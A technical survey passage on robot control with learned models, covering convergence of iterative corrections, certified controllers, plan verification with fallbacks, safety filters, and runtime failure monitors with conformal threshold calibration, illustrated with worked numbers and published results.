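The spread in step 3 works like the fraction s that damped the gripper's corrections. In simulation, a version with a constant spread overshot and had larger errors after the fourth step. Chi and colleagues also tested a simple rule that makes the swing harder when the tip passes short of the target and gentler when it passes beyond. Near the speed at which the rope just clears the top of its swing, a tiny change in the action switches the rope between quite different motions. The simple rule oscillated there without reaching the target, while the trained network predicted the switch and reached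 the target.

There is no proof that these corrections converge, so the arm measures every attempt directly and stops when the rope comes close enough to the target, rather than when the corrections become small. This works only if the same action produces nearly the same motion each time and a miss does no harm.

### Corrections that point nearly the right way

The network can misjudge the size of a change and still improve the next swing, provided that it gets the direction roughly right. Engineers had long since worked out how rough the direction can be for simpler robots. For the gripper that corrected a single distance, the model had to predict the right direction and not understate the movement by more than half. With several numbers to correct at once, the true response G and the model's response M become matrices, and the errors follow

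e(k+1) = (I − s · G · M⁻¹) e(k)

where e(k) is the list of errors after k corrections, s is the fraction of each correction that the robot applies, and I is the matrix that leaves every list unchanged.

Suppose someone mounted the gripper's camera with a twist, so that every movement goes off at an angle θ from the intended direction. One correction then multiplies the distance from the target by √(1 − 2s·cos θ + s²). From a start of 10 mm, this leaves the following distances, in millimetres:

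| Twist | Full correction | Half correction | One tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 5.2 | 6.2 | 9.1 |
| 60° | 10.0 | 8.7 | 9.5 |
| 80° | 12.9 | 10.4 | 9.9 |
| 100° | 15.3 | 11.9 | 10.2 |

At 60°, full corrections move the gripper around the target forever at the same distance, while half corrections bring it closer. At any angle θ below 90°, corrections bring the gripper closer if the fraction s applied is less than 2·cos θ. Above 90°, every correction increases the distance, however small.

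The general condition is that G · M⁻¹ is positive definite, which means that for every error the actual effect of the correction lies within 90° of the intended one. *Visual Servoing* (Chaumette, Hutchinson and Corke, 2016) gives this condition for a robot that moves a camera until the image matches a goal image. The true response depends on the distance to each visible point. A single camera does not measure these distances directly, so the controller has to use estimates, and Chaumette and colleagues say the condition holds if these are "not too coarse". In one simulation with a large starting error, a controller that used the distances at the goal throughout still reached the goal, though along an awkward path.

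A camera can settle in the wrong place even with good estimates. It can move in six ways, but four points in an image give eight coordinates to correct. Some combinations of errors produce corrections that cancel out, so the controller commands no movement. Chaumette and colleagues show a case in which the image error shrank smoothly at every iteration, yet the camera stopped far from its goal. For such systems, they prove convergence only when the camera starts close enough to the goal. How close remains an open question, although the range is surprisingly large in practice. Some engineers estimate the response matrix from data, for example with a neural network, which avoids calibration but provides no theoretical analysis of stability.

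### When the error grows before it shrinks

A repeated movement consists of hundreds of commands over time, and a model can be right about its slow parts and wrong about its fast ones. Owens, Hätönen and Daley (2006), in *Robust Gradient-based Discrete-time Iterative Learning Control Algorithms*, therefore apply the 90° limit to each frequency in the movement. For a controller that inverts its model, the error is certain to shrink on every trial if

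|1 − β · U| < 1

at every frequency, where β is the fraction of the correction applied and U is the true response divided by the modelled one. U is a complex number, which records both a difference in size and a shift in timing. Consider a delay of 25 ms that the model omits. In a part of the movement that repeats once a second, this is a shift of 9°, which does little harm. In a part that repeats ten times a second, it is 90°, and no positive β makes that part of the error shrink. Owens and colleagues show that an update based on the gradient of the error uses smaller corrections at high frequencies, so it tolerates larger errors there. It still needs the shift to stay below 90°.

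A weaker condition is enough if the error only has to shrink eventually. *A Learning-Based Method for High-Performance Tracking Control* (Bristow, Tharayil and Alleyne, 2006) shows that for some linear systems an engineer needs to know only the sign of the robot's immediate response and an upper limit on its size. Such a guarantee can be useless in practice. In the paper's example, the error provably converges to zero but first grows by nine orders of magnitude over 12 iterations, so an error of 1 mm would become 1,000 km.

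The growth occurs because correcting the start of a movement disturbs what follows. Suppose each correction halves both an early error and a late error, but also adds ten times the early error to the late one. If the early error starts at 1 mm and the late error at 0 mm, the late error goes to 10, 10, 7.5 and 5 mm over the first four corrections and then keeps shrinking. In a movement with 50 commands, each disturbance causes further ones. Bristow and colleagues recommend filtering out fast corrections, which prevents much of this growth but leaves the fast part of the error uncorrected. They also advise watching several more iterations after the error appears to have converged, because fast errors can start growing that late.

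A knot-tying robot shows how much model error such a loop tolerates and how it can go wrong. In *Learning Dynamic Rope Manipulation Using Task-Level Iterative Learning Control*, Suresh and Atkeson had an arm flick a hanging rope into an overhand knot in about half a second. Instead of a trained network, they used a simple physical model of 11 links, with the same settings for every rope. After each attempt, the program compared the rope's shape when it struck itself to the shape in a human demonstration, then used the model to correct the command. The arm learned the knot on all seven ropes within ten attempts.

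For one rope, Suresh and Atkeson deliberately made the model worse by lowering its stiffness. The arm succeeded after four attempts whether the modelled stiffness was at its usual value or 10 or 100 times lower. At 1,000 times lower, the arm failed because a single correction put the rope into a motion from which later corrections could not recover. Continued learning could also undo a knot that the arm had mastered, so they stopped the learning at the first success. The arm then repeated each learned command 40 times without a failure.

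The conditions on direction and gain also assume that the task stays the same between attempts. Nigam and colleagues allow for random disturbances and prove that the average error falls while its variation stays bounded, but an individual attempt can still be worse than the last one.

### Certified controllers in 2026

The contraction in *Neural Lander* applies to the command at a single instant. More recent work tries to certify the robot's motion, proving that a robot knocked off its intended path will return to it. In *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026) train a controller together with a metric, a rule for measuring the distance between two states, and prove that this distance shrinks over time throughout a region of states.

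Earlier methods often checked the condition at sampled points, which left it unproved between them. Harapanahalli and colleagues instead put a whole range of positions, speeds and angles into the equations and obtain a lower and an upper limit for every entry of a matrix that determines whether distances shrink. For a drone with ten state variables, checking every combination of these limits would take 2¹⁰⁰ tests. A known theorem reduces this to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which a graphics processor can run in parallel and repeat during training.

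Range calculations can overestimate the range of a result because they treat two appearances of the same quantity as if they could vary independently. Whether the proof succeeds can therefore depend on how the formula is written. In one small example, the result must not exceed zero. The usual form gives an upper limit of 1.5, so the proof fails, but an equivalent form gives exactly zero and the proof succeeds.

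Training the drone's controller took under 11 minutes. The certified region covers 20 m in each direction, speeds up to 5 m/s along each axis and tilts up to 22.5°. The guaranteed convergence is slow, with the distance in the metric halving about every seven seconds. The limits on the metric also allow the ordinary distance to grow by a factor of up to about seven before it shrinks.

The test was a simulation with known equations that include only thrust and gravity, so the certificate does not cover the air forces that Shi and colleagues had to learn. It also does not yet account for limits on the control inputs or guarantee that the drone stays inside the certified region. Some simulated drones left the region and came back, which is encouraging, but the proof does not cover such returns.

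*ContractionPPO* (2026) seeks a similar certificate for a four-legged robot by training a walking controller and a metric together. *Contraction Metric Based Safe Reinforcement Learning Force Control for a Hydraulic Actuator* (2026) uses contraction to protect a real machine while its controller is still learning by trial and error. A filter checks whether each proposed command would keep neighbouring motions converging and, if not, makes the smallest change that restores convergence. The filter has to predict how the actuator will respond, so a prediction error can make an unsafe command look acceptable.

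## Executing only verified plans, and what to do when none passes

Most loops that use a learned model have no convergence proof like the landing drone's. A program can still check each finished plan and let the robot execute only those that pass. The robot then needs a fallback for when no plan passes.

### Refining plans until one passes

A diffusion model generates data by starting from random numbers and removing noise in steps. Lakshminarayanan, Phadake and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Constraint-Aware Diffusion Predictive Control*, trained such models on 96 human demonstrations of a simulated arm that moves its tip past six obstacles to a goal line. They then added forbidden regions that were absent from the demonstrations. Their controller adapts to the new regions by changing the random numbers, without retraining the model. At each control step it works as follows:

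1. The model generates four plans of eight stages each.
2. The program makes five small changes to each plan's random numbers, guided by the gradient of a penalty for violations.
3. It verifies each plan by checking the forbidden regions, the limits on the commands, and whether the positions agree with a simple motion model to within 2.5 cm per stage.
4. If any plans pass, it picks the one closest to the rest of the previous plan, and the arm executes the first command.
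5. If none passes, it refines the plans for up to ten more rounds and stops as soon as one passes.
6. If there is still none, the arm executes the next unused command of the previous plan. It may do this for three steps in a row.
7. After that, or if there is no previous plan, it takes the new plan whose worst violation is smallest and executes the first command.

The refinement in step 2 gives each plan a weight of exp(−β·Φ), where Φ is the penalty and β sets how strongly violations reduce the weight. A plan that cuts 1 cm into a forbidden region at one stage has a penalty of about 0.01. Its weight is 0.9 when β is 10, almost the same as a permitted plan's, and below 0.0001 when β is 1,000. After each control step, the program adds 500·(f − 0.25) to β, where f is the share of plans that failed verification before the extra rounds. β rises by 375 if all four plans fail and falls by 125 if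 all four pass.

Reusing the previous plan makes sense if that plan passed verification, the forbidden regions have not moved and the arm has followed the plan accurately. The algorithm does not ensure that the previous plan passed. After step 7 it stores the rest of the failed plan as the previous plan and resets the reuse counter, so the next three commands can also come from a plan that never passed. Verification also stops at the eighth stage, so a plan can pass even if it leads towards an obstacle just past its end. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues call these fallback choices heuristic and say they do not guarantee that a later plan will pass.

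The tests used three layouts of forbidden regions, with 50 simulated episodes for each. The first three columns below give the share of episodes in which the arm reached the goal without entering a forbidden region.

| Controller | Left | Right | Both | Violating steps per episode | Steps that needed a fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model alone | 10% | 6% | 2% | 16.7 | – |
| Verification and reuse, no refinement | 90% | 46% | 48% | 3.2 | 12% |
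| Full method | 94% | 80% | 74% | 0.7 | 5% |
| Rival that projects plans into the permitted region | 90% | 78% | 46% | 0.9 | – |

Verification and reuse account for most of the improvement on the left layout, while refinement matters more on the other two. Some violations remain even with the full method, partly because the program checks predicted positions, which the arm does not follow exactly. When Lakshminarayanan and colleagues added a 2.5 cm buffer around the forbidden regions during planning, violating steps fell to 0.07 per episode and success on the hardest layout rose to 90 per cent, although the rival method reached 100 per cent. The share of steps that needed a fallback rose from 5 to 13 per cent. A stricter check rejects more plans, so the fallback rate can rise even as the robot behaves more safely.

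### A plan that must end in a safe state

The controller in Hose, Köhler and colleagues (2023), *Approximate non-linear model predictive control with safety-augmented neural networks*, always has a plan in reserve that has already passed its checks. Its network learned to imitate a slow but reliable planner. The network does not predict what the machine will do, because known equations are available for that. At each step, the program measures the state, and the network produces a plan of ten commands. The program simulates the plan and accepts it only if

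- every state and command stays within its limits,
- the last state lies in a terminal set, a region in which a simple controller can keep the machine safe indefinitely, and
- the plan costs no more than the plan already held.

Otherwise it keeps the held plan. Suppose the machine starts with a plan that passes the first two tests, for example by standing still. The proof that it will always have one goes step by step:

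1. The machine executes the first command of its plan. The plan has passed, so the command and the state it leads to are within limits.
2. The model is exact, so the machine is now in the state that the plan predicted. The remaining nine commands are therefore still valid and still end in the terminal set.
3. Inside that set, the simple controller has a permitted command that keeps the machine in the set. The program adds this command to the end.
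4. The machine again holds a plan of ten commands that passes both tests. It either keeps this plan or replaces it with one from the network that also passes, and the argument starts again.

The network can therefore produce useless plans forever without making the machine unsafe. The cost test also ensures convergence. Each step reduces the cost of the held plan by at least the cost of that step, and the plan's cost can't fall below zero. A plan with a cost of 10, for example, allows at most ten steps that cost 1 or more. The step costs must then shrink towards zero, which happens only as the machine approaches its target.

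Hose and colleagues tested the method on simulations of a chemical reactor and a quadcopter near a wall. Adding the checks to the network raised the share of simulations that stayed within limits from 84.8 to 100 per cent for the quadcopter and from 99.9 to 100 per cent for the reactor. In one run, the unchecked quadcopter hit the wall, while the checked one avoided it by using its held plan for three steps. The network and the check together took about 0.2 ms per step for the quadcopter, compared with more than 1.5 seconds for solving the planning problem directly.

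The network was trained to imitate a planner that keeps some distance from the limits, so that slightly inaccurate copies of its plans still pass and fewer are rejected. The proof would hold even if the network's plans failed every time, but the machine would then follow only its initial plan and the simple controller.

### How much free space a plan needs

Suppose a mobile robot moves at 1 m/s and can brake at 2 m/s², like the cart in the first section, and a command takes 0.2 s to have any effect. The robot travels 20 cm in that time, so its stopping distance is

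0.2 × 1 + 1² / (2 × 2) = 0.45 m

The robot needs at least 0.45 m of free space before it may accept any plan, because even stopping at once uses that much. A plan to keep driving needs more: if the robot makes a decision every 0.1 s and covers 10 cm in that time, it must still have 0.45 m free at the next decision. It may therefore drive on for one more step with 0.55 m free, but with only 0.45 m it must order the stop it has held in reserve.

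A wrong model invalidates step 2 of the proof, because the robot is no longer in the state that its plan predicted. If the floor is dusty and the brakes achieve only 1.5 m/s², the robot needs 0.53 m to stop and overruns its limit by 8 cm. If it is also moving at 1.1 m/s when its sensors report 1.0 m/s, it needs 0.62 m. Every plan passed its check in both cases. A person who steps into the path also invalidates the proof, even if the model is exact, because the held plan was checked when the path was empty.

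The usual remedy is to plan for the worst values engineers consider possible. A robot that always keeps 0.62 m free can stop in time despite both errors, but it will refuse some narrow passages it could safely use. Hose and colleagues leave model errors to future work, and their simulations used the same equations as their check.

### Predictive safety filters and Simplex

A predictive safety filter applies the same reasoning to single commands from any source, including a human driver. *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) describes a filter that searches for backup plans ending in a terminal safe set and picks the one whose first command is closest to the requested command. If a learned controller requests a speed of 1.2 m/s but the robot could stop in time from at most 1.0 m/s, the filter sends 1.0 m/s. If the request is safe, the filter passes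 it on unchanged.

When the search fails, the filter looks for a backup plan one step shorter. With a perfect model such a plan exists, because the remaining steps of the previous plan qualify. If the search keeps failing, the robot follows ever shorter plans until it reaches the safe set, where a simple controller takes over. If the model is uncertain, the filter plans with extra distance from the limits. This margin grows along the plan so that the real path stays within it with a chosen probability. Wabersich and Zeilinger illustrated the filter on a simulated pendulum that had to swing up without passing the upright position.

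In a later paper, *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021), Wabersich and Zeilinger warn that minor deviations from the model, such as a small push, can leave the machine in a state from which no permitted plan exists, so the original filter fails. They add a second planning problem that always has a solution because it permits constraint violations at a penalty. Its solutions lead the machine back to states where the original filter works. They showed this recovery only in numerical examples.

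The Simplex architecture is an older and simpler arrangement that combines a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe with a simple controller that engineers trust. A monitor switches to the trusted controller before the system leaves the states from which that controller can recover. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first used the design to try out new, complex controllers on safety-critical systems. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) applies it to robots that follow a path, with a monitor that also switches back to the high-performance controller once the robot is safe and stable.

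A filter changes a command as little as possible, whereas Simplex replaces the whole controller with a trusted one. Simplex needs no search while the robot is moving, but it can be overcautious. If the trusted controller can recover from 30 cm off the path but engineers have proved recovery only from 10 cm, the monitor has to switch at 10 cm. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) reduces this problem by giving the monitor several trusted controllers and calculating the recoverable region for the current situation. The design kept a path-following robot safe when the researchers injected faults, and it protected a robot whose main controller had learned by imitation. The tests included a physical robot and two kinds of simulation.

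*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda without test results, recommends Simplex for systems with learned parts that are too complex to verify completely. Simplex's trusted controller needs a reliable description of the robot and its surroundings, which is hard to supply for tasks such as carrying an open bag.

### Filters built on learned models

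Engineers have no equations for a spilling bag, so some recent filters use a learned model instead. Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, built a predictive filter on an ensemble of neural networks. To prevent model exploitation, every backup plan must stay where the networks roughly agree. The measure of agreement is

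N / (N + D)

where N is the variance due to random noise in the system and D is the variance due to disagreement between the networks, averaged over the measured quantities. With N = 4 and D = 1 it is 0.8. If D rises to 12 it is 0.25, and the filter may rule out the plan.

Frauenknecht and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, the real outcomes stay inside the predicted range. The proof assumes that the networks have negligible bias wherever they agree. This assumption can fail, as the Wall data in the door-navigation task show, because networks trained on the same wrong positions can agree on the same wrong prediction. The proof covers the full version of the filter, but Frauenknecht and colleagues tested a simplified version, which made learning by trial and error substantially safer than earlier neural-network filters did.

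For tasks with camera images, *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) introduced safety filters that work on the latent states of a world model. A network learns a safety value V for each latent state, which estimates how close the robot will come to failure if it acts as safely as possible from that state. A negative value means that failure is unavoidable. Before each action, the world model predicts the next latent state. If V for that state is above a threshold, the robot executes the action; otherwise, a learned safety policy takes over. In simulation and on a physical arm, the filter prevented failures such as spilling the contents of a bag or toppling objects.

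Both V and the safety policy are trained inside the world model, so they inherit its errors. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a simulated car whose training data never showed it entering a forbidden area. When the model predicted a drive into that area, the imagined car jumped to a safe place, so a filter relying on this prediction would approve the drive.

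Seo and colleagues' own filter, UNISafe, treats strong disagreement within an ensemble as a failure to avoid. They tested it on a simulated arm that pulls the middle block from a stack of three, with 1,000 different starts. The arm toppled the stack in 41 per cent of trials without a filter, 30 per cent with the earlier latent filter and 20 per cent with UNISafe. Trials that ran out of time rose from 1 to 8 per cent, and UNISafe overrode 38 per cent of actions, compared with 7 per cent for the earlier filter. UNISafe also reduced collapses when a physical arm replayed 50 action sequences that had brought down a Jenga tower. Seo and colleagues do not claim a guarantee for the whole filter, and they point out that predictions can be wrong even in familiar situations.

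An ensemble can also be "confidently wrong", as Cao and Bansal (2026) put it in *When World Models Lie*. They drove a simulated car into a slippery zone where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The ensemble's disagreement hardly changed, UNISafe did not intervene in time, and the car crashed.

Cao and Bansal measure the model's error directly, as the distance between the predicted latent state and the observed one. Their filter considers every latent state within some radius of the next prediction and uses the lowest V it can find there. A large recent error widens the radius and makes the filter more cautious. The radius is the size that a fraction 1 − a of past errors stayed below, up to a fixed maximum. After each step, the program updates a by

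a(new) = a + 0.05 · (0.2 − miss)

where miss is 1 if the latest error exceeded the radius and 0 if it did not. A miss lowers a by 0.04, so the radius grows. Any other step raises a by 0.01, so the radius shrinks a little.

One experiment compared four filters, one of them new, in 480 runs on a physical arm that tips a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. The arm replayed recorded movements, half of which had originally failed. With familiar movements, all four filters prevented many failures. When the filters received camera images that were ten steps old, the new filter prevented twice as many failures as the best of the other three.

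Cao and Bansal prove a bound on how often the prediction error exceeds the radius, but the bound is loose. With the settings used on the arm, it allows this in a fraction 0.45 + 17/T of the steps in a run of T steps, which is 55 per cent for a run of 170 steps. The bound holds with a probability of at least 75 per cent and does not limit how often accidents happen. Cao and Bansal say that the filter reacts to errors after they appear and gives no formal safety guarantee.

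### Stop, recover, replan, call a human

Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, use a learned world model only to rank candidate plans by expected progress and risk. A shield of eight fixed checks, with no learned parts, determines which candidates the robot may execute. The checks cover collisions, joint limits, speed, balance and forbidden areas, among others. One requires that the robot can still brake safely after the part of the plan it is about to execute, which is the recursive condition again.

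If no candidate passes, the robot goes through four fallbacks in order until one succeeds:

1. Stop, using a braking manoeuvre that engineers have verified in advance.
2. Recover, by reversing to the last position from which some candidate passed.
3. Replan, with more candidates, greater variety and a shorter horizon.
4. Call a human to operate the robot remotely, and save the recording for later analysis.

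Zhong and colleagues assume that the verified stop is available in every state in which the robot may operate. This is reasonable for a slow wheeled robot on a level floor, but not for a humanoid that falls when its power is cut or a robotaxi in moving traffic. The assumption also leaves the order of the fallbacks unclear. If stopping always succeeds, a robot that tries fallbacks only until one works never reaches the other three. Those three make more sense as ways to resume work after a stop. Reversing then needs its own check, since someone may have moved behind the robot.

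They ran 600 episodes per configuration in a household-task simulator. The percentages are shares of episodes.

| Configuration | Success | Collision | Stuck | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No screening | 54% | 18% | 12% | 0% |
| Shield only | 55% | 4% | 17% | 11% |
| Ranking only | 59% | 9% | 10% | 0% |
| Shield and ranking | 62% | 3% | 9% | 8% |

The shield prevented most collisions but left the robot stuck more often, and the ranking reversed this pattern. The robot still collided in 3 per cent of episodes, so either a plan that passes all eight checks or a fallback can end in a collision. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the 3-point gain in success over ranking alone could be due to chance. They did not try the system on a physical robot or test the four fallbacks separately, so it remains an assumption that a safe stop always exists.

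### Counting fallbacks

Zhong and colleagues argue that researchers must report how often a robot uses each fallback, because a robot that stops constantly has few collisions and does no work. Their own results give only one total for all four. Published rates are also hard to compare because they count different things:

| Controller | Rate | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, no buffer | 5% | Control steps with no verified plan after extra refinement |
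| Hose and colleagues, quadcopter | 8% | Control steps that used the held plan |
| Hose and colleagues, reactor | 49% | Control steps that used the held plan |
| Seo and colleagues, block task | 38% | Actions that the filter overrode |
| Zhong and colleagues, full system | 8% | Episodes with a fallback |

The diffusion controller took about 69 steps to reach the goal, so a rate of 5 per cent means three or four fallback steps in an average episode. The share of episodes with at least one fallback could be far higher than 8 per cent. The reactor's 49 per cent is less worrying than it looks, because in 99.9 per cent of those cases the held plan had a lower objective value than the network's. For the quadcopter, 72.5 per cent of rejected plans would have broken a limit on its state. A useful report therefore gives the rate per step and per episode, the reason for each fallback and which fallback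 the robot used.

### When the answer comes too late

A plan that passes every check must also arrive in time to be used. In Lee's time budget, estimating the state, computing the plan and sending the command must together take less than one control period minus a margin for delays. With a period of 100 ms, 15 ms for estimation, 5 ms for sending and a margin of 20 ms, the planner has 60 ms. Every cycle must meet this limit, because a single overrun leaves the robot acting on an old measurement. The planner should also start from the state the robot will be in when the command takes effect, because the robot keeps moving during the computation.

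The controller can treat a late plan as one that failed verification. In Hose and colleagues' scheme, this does not reduce safety, because the next command of the held plan is ready and the proof never requires a new plan. Lee warns against limiting a late or faulty command to the permitted range and sending it anyway, since a command within its limits can still lead to a state with no safe continuation.

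The diffusion controller needs about 1.0 s per control step on a data-centre graphics processor. A simulation can be paused for that long, but Lakshminarayanan and colleagues give no rule for what a moving arm should do in the meantime. Their limit of ten extra refinement rounds does not cap the time those rounds take.

Zhong and colleagues let the world model run separately, so the robot never waits for it. If the latest ranking is too old, the robot ignores it and chooses among the candidates that pass the shield. In tests on real hardware, a full decision on the robot's own computer took a median of 590 ms, and the slowest 1 per cent took at least 870 ms. With a faster computer nearby, these figures fell to 165 and 310 ms, and 0.4 per cent of decisions missed the 300 ms limit. The 310 ms and 0.4 per cent figures are slightly inconsistent, because if 1 per cent of decisions take at least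 310 ms, at least 1 per cent should miss the limit.

The shield takes 14 ms and always runs on the robot. At 1 m/s, the robot moves 1.4 cm in that time. It moves 59 cm, more than the 45 cm it needs to stop, during a median decision by the world model on the same computer.

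## Detecting failure during a task, and choosing between retreat, correction and help

A plan that passed every check before execution can still fail when an object slips or a grasp misses. Many robot arms have no finished plan to check, because a policy (here, a network trained on human demonstrations) turns each camera image directly into the next short sequence of movements. Such a robot needs a runtime monitor to detect failures and a fallback to deal with them. The fallback can back the arm away, try to correct the mistake or hand the task to a person, but a fallback can also spoil a run that was going well.

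### Unfamiliar images and scattered actions

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents FIPER, a monitor that needs no recordings of failures. Such recordings are hard to collect because staging failures endangers the robot and there are too many ways to fail. FIPER works with policies that generate actions partly at random, so the same image can lead to different actions. It computes two scores each time the policy chooses new actions.

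One score measures how unfamiliar the camera image is. A fixed network with random weights turns the policy's internal summary of the image into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to reproduce these lists on images from successful runs. The score is the size of the difference between the two networks' outputs, which is larger for unfamiliar images because the second network was not trained on them.

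The other score measures how widely the proposed actions scatter. The program samples between 30 and 256 proposals from the policy for the same image, divides the space around the gripper into cells, and calculates the share p of proposals in each cell. It computes the entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, for each future step and adds up the results. If half the proposals pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the entropy is 1 bit. If they spread evenly over 16 cells, it is 4 bits. The average distance between proposals could be the same in both cases, but the policy lacks a clear option only in the second.

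FIPER adds up each score over a window of recent steps, so a single odd image does not trigger an alarm. It also requires both totals to exceed their thresholds. A policy can often cope with an unfamiliar object, and its proposals can scatter during a successful run simply because the human demonstrations varied. Römer and colleagues tested what happens when either score is enough, with two types of threshold:

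| Threshold | Scores needed | Failures caught | Successful runs flagged | Time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different at each step | Both | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| Different at each step | Either | 100% | 95% | 2% |
| Constant | Both | 59% | 13% | 45% |
| Constant | Either | 93% | 57% | 20% |

Alarm time is given as a share of the maximum run length, averaged over the failures caught. With the step-by-step threshold, an alarm on either score flags nearly every run almost immediately, so it does not distinguish failures from successes. With the constant threshold, it flags over half of the successful runs but could still suit a robot whose failures endanger people.

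The 91 per cent in the first row is an average over five tasks:

| Task | Test runs | Failures caught | Successful runs flagged | Time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks (simulated) | 400 | 75% | 43% | 32% |
| Stacking blocks (simulated) | 800 | 84% | 38% | 28% |
| PushT (simulated) | 300 | 98% | 56% | 32% |
| Folding a rope into a pretzel (physical arm) | 20 | 100% | 30% | 33% |
| Pushing a chair under a table (physical robot) | 20 | 100% | 7% | 27% |

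The perfect detection on physical robots is based on few failures. Only ten of the rope runs failed, and a monitor that misses a quarter of all failures would still catch all ten about 6 per cent of the time. The alarm times also do not show how long the robot had left before the mistake became irreversible. Some of the rope failures occurred because Römer and colleagues had twisted the rope about its own axis, which changes how it bends. The twist becomes visible only when the arm has put one end down and the rope springs back, so a monitor that relies on images cannot warn any earlier.

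### Setting the threshold

Conformal calibration lets engineers choose an alarm threshold from successful runs alone. They set it according to the rate of false alarms they accept, such as 5 per cent of successful runs.

1. The robot completes the task successfully 99 times, and the program records the highest score in each run.
2. The program multiplies 95 per cent by 99 + 1, which gives 95, and takes the 95th smallest score as the threshold.
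3. The robot completes another successful run under the same conditions. Its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a ranking of all 100 scores.
4. The score exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top five places. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 5 per cent.

The limit covers a whole run because the calculation uses each run's highest score. It still holds when FIPER requires both scores to raise an alarm, since the combined alarm cannot occur more often than an alarm on either score alone.

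The step-by-step threshold that produced the best results has no such guarantee. It limits the chance of a false alarm at each step, but the chance of at least one grows over the run. With a 5 per cent chance at each of 20 independent steps, 64 per cent of successful runs would trigger an alarm. Scores at neighbouring steps are related, so the real figure is lower, but it can still be far above 5 per cent.

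Conformal calibration uses only successful runs, so it does not limit how many failures the monitor misses. A monitor that produced random numbers would meet the 5 per cent target for false alarms but catch only 5 per cent of failures.

The limit also applies only to runs like those used for calibration. If new lighting raises every score, more successful runs will cross the threshold. Römer and colleagues set false-alarm targets of 1 to 10 per cent, but the constant threshold flagged 13 per cent of successful runs. They attribute the excess to test runs with changed objects and positions, which the calibration runs did not include. *SAFECAST* (2026) studies whether training on deliberately altered scenes makes failure detectors more robust to such changes.

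With a 5 per cent target, the guarantee also requires at least 19 successful calibration runs, but Römer and colleagues had only ten for their physical tasks. For ten runs, the rule multiplies 0.95 by 11 and rounds up to 11, but there is no 11th score, so no threshold can give the guarantee. They also used the same runs to train the unfamiliarity score and to set the threshold, although the proof requires separate runs.

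### Monitors on physical robots in 2026

More recent monitors use world models or recorded failures. *Foresight* (2026) describes a monitor that detects failures from the latent states a world model predicts for the robot's actions. The monitor learns from runs labelled only as successes or failures and doesn't need access to the policy's internals. It detected failures in three sets of simulated tasks and on real robots, and was particularly useful on longer tasks. But large world models are slow to run, which makes the method hard to use on the robot's own computer or for fast movements.

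In *Back on Track*, Crosby, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor to estimate how close a policy is to completing its task. The estimate falls towards −1 as the policy nears success and stays near +1 otherwise. The monitor averages the last three estimates and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold. The threshold starts high and falls during roughly the first 120 images, because every run looks far from success at first. In simulation, the monitor raised an alarm in 94 per cent of the runs that the policy would have failed and 16 per cent of those it would have completed. These rates are better than FIPER's, but Crosby and colleagues trained the monitor on both failures and successes, under the same conditions as the test.

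Another test used a Franka arm to open the cloth lid of a lunchbox. The monitor raised no alarm in 16 of 50 runs, and all 16 succeeded. All 20 failures came after an alarm. The remaining 14 runs succeeded after an alarm, but the alarm had triggered a correction, so it is unclear how many would have succeeded without it.

Even a good monitor can raise more false alarms than correct ones if failures are rare. Suppose a policy fails in 10 of 100 runs. With FIPER's average rates, the monitor raises about 9 correct alarms and 32 false ones. With Crosby and colleagues' rates from simulation, it raises about 9 correct alarms and 14 false ones. In both cases, most of the runs the fallback interrupts would have succeeded, so the number of good runs it spoils matters as much as the number of failing runs it rescues.

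### Carrying on with an empty gripper

Without a monitor, a policy may continue as if its last action had worked. *LIBERO-Recover* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects 2,178 situations in which policies had made a mistake on simulated household tasks but could still have completed them. In one, the arm failed to grasp a black bowl and then moved its empty gripper along the usual path to the plate.

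Liu and colleagues restarted six policies from these situations. OpenVLA-OFT, one of the better ones, solves 97 per cent of the ordinary tasks. Its success after a mistake depended on what the recovery required:

| Recovery requires | Success |
|---|---|
| Repeating the failed action | 48% |
| Adapting it, for example to a container that has fallen on its side | 26% |
| First restoring an object that the mistake displaced | 14% |
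| First clearing something else out of the way | 5% |

Training on human recoveries raised the recovery rate only slightly, from 23 to 25 per cent, while success on ordinary tasks fell from 97.1 to 96.6 per cent. Both rates are averages over four groups of tasks. Learned recovery behaviour may be of little use if the policy does not detect during a run that something has gone wrong.

Repeated attempts also tend to make things worse, because each one can push objects further out of place. In one group of tasks, the policies' average success rate fell from 35.5 per cent before the failure to 4.0 per cent after it. An early alarm is therefore valuable even if the fallback is simple.

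### A scripted retreat against a learned corrector

The simplest fallback moves the arm back to where it was a little earlier and lets the policy try again. Sheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?*, compared it with a trained alternative on four simulated tasks. The policy was π0.5, which takes camera images and a written instruction. When the arm stalled late in a run, one of two fallbacks took control for 40 steps:

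- The learned corrector is a small network that reads the 14 joint angles and produces new ones. It learned from 116 successful rescues by a planner with full access to the simulator.
- The scripted retreat moves the joints in a straight line back to their positions 120 steps earlier. It involves no learning.

The policy then resumed control. The policy samples its actions at random, so a run can succeed on a second try without any help. In 39 to 60 per cent of scenes, depending on the task, three runs from the same start did not all end the same way. Sheng and colleagues therefore repeated every scene with no fallback, as a placebo.

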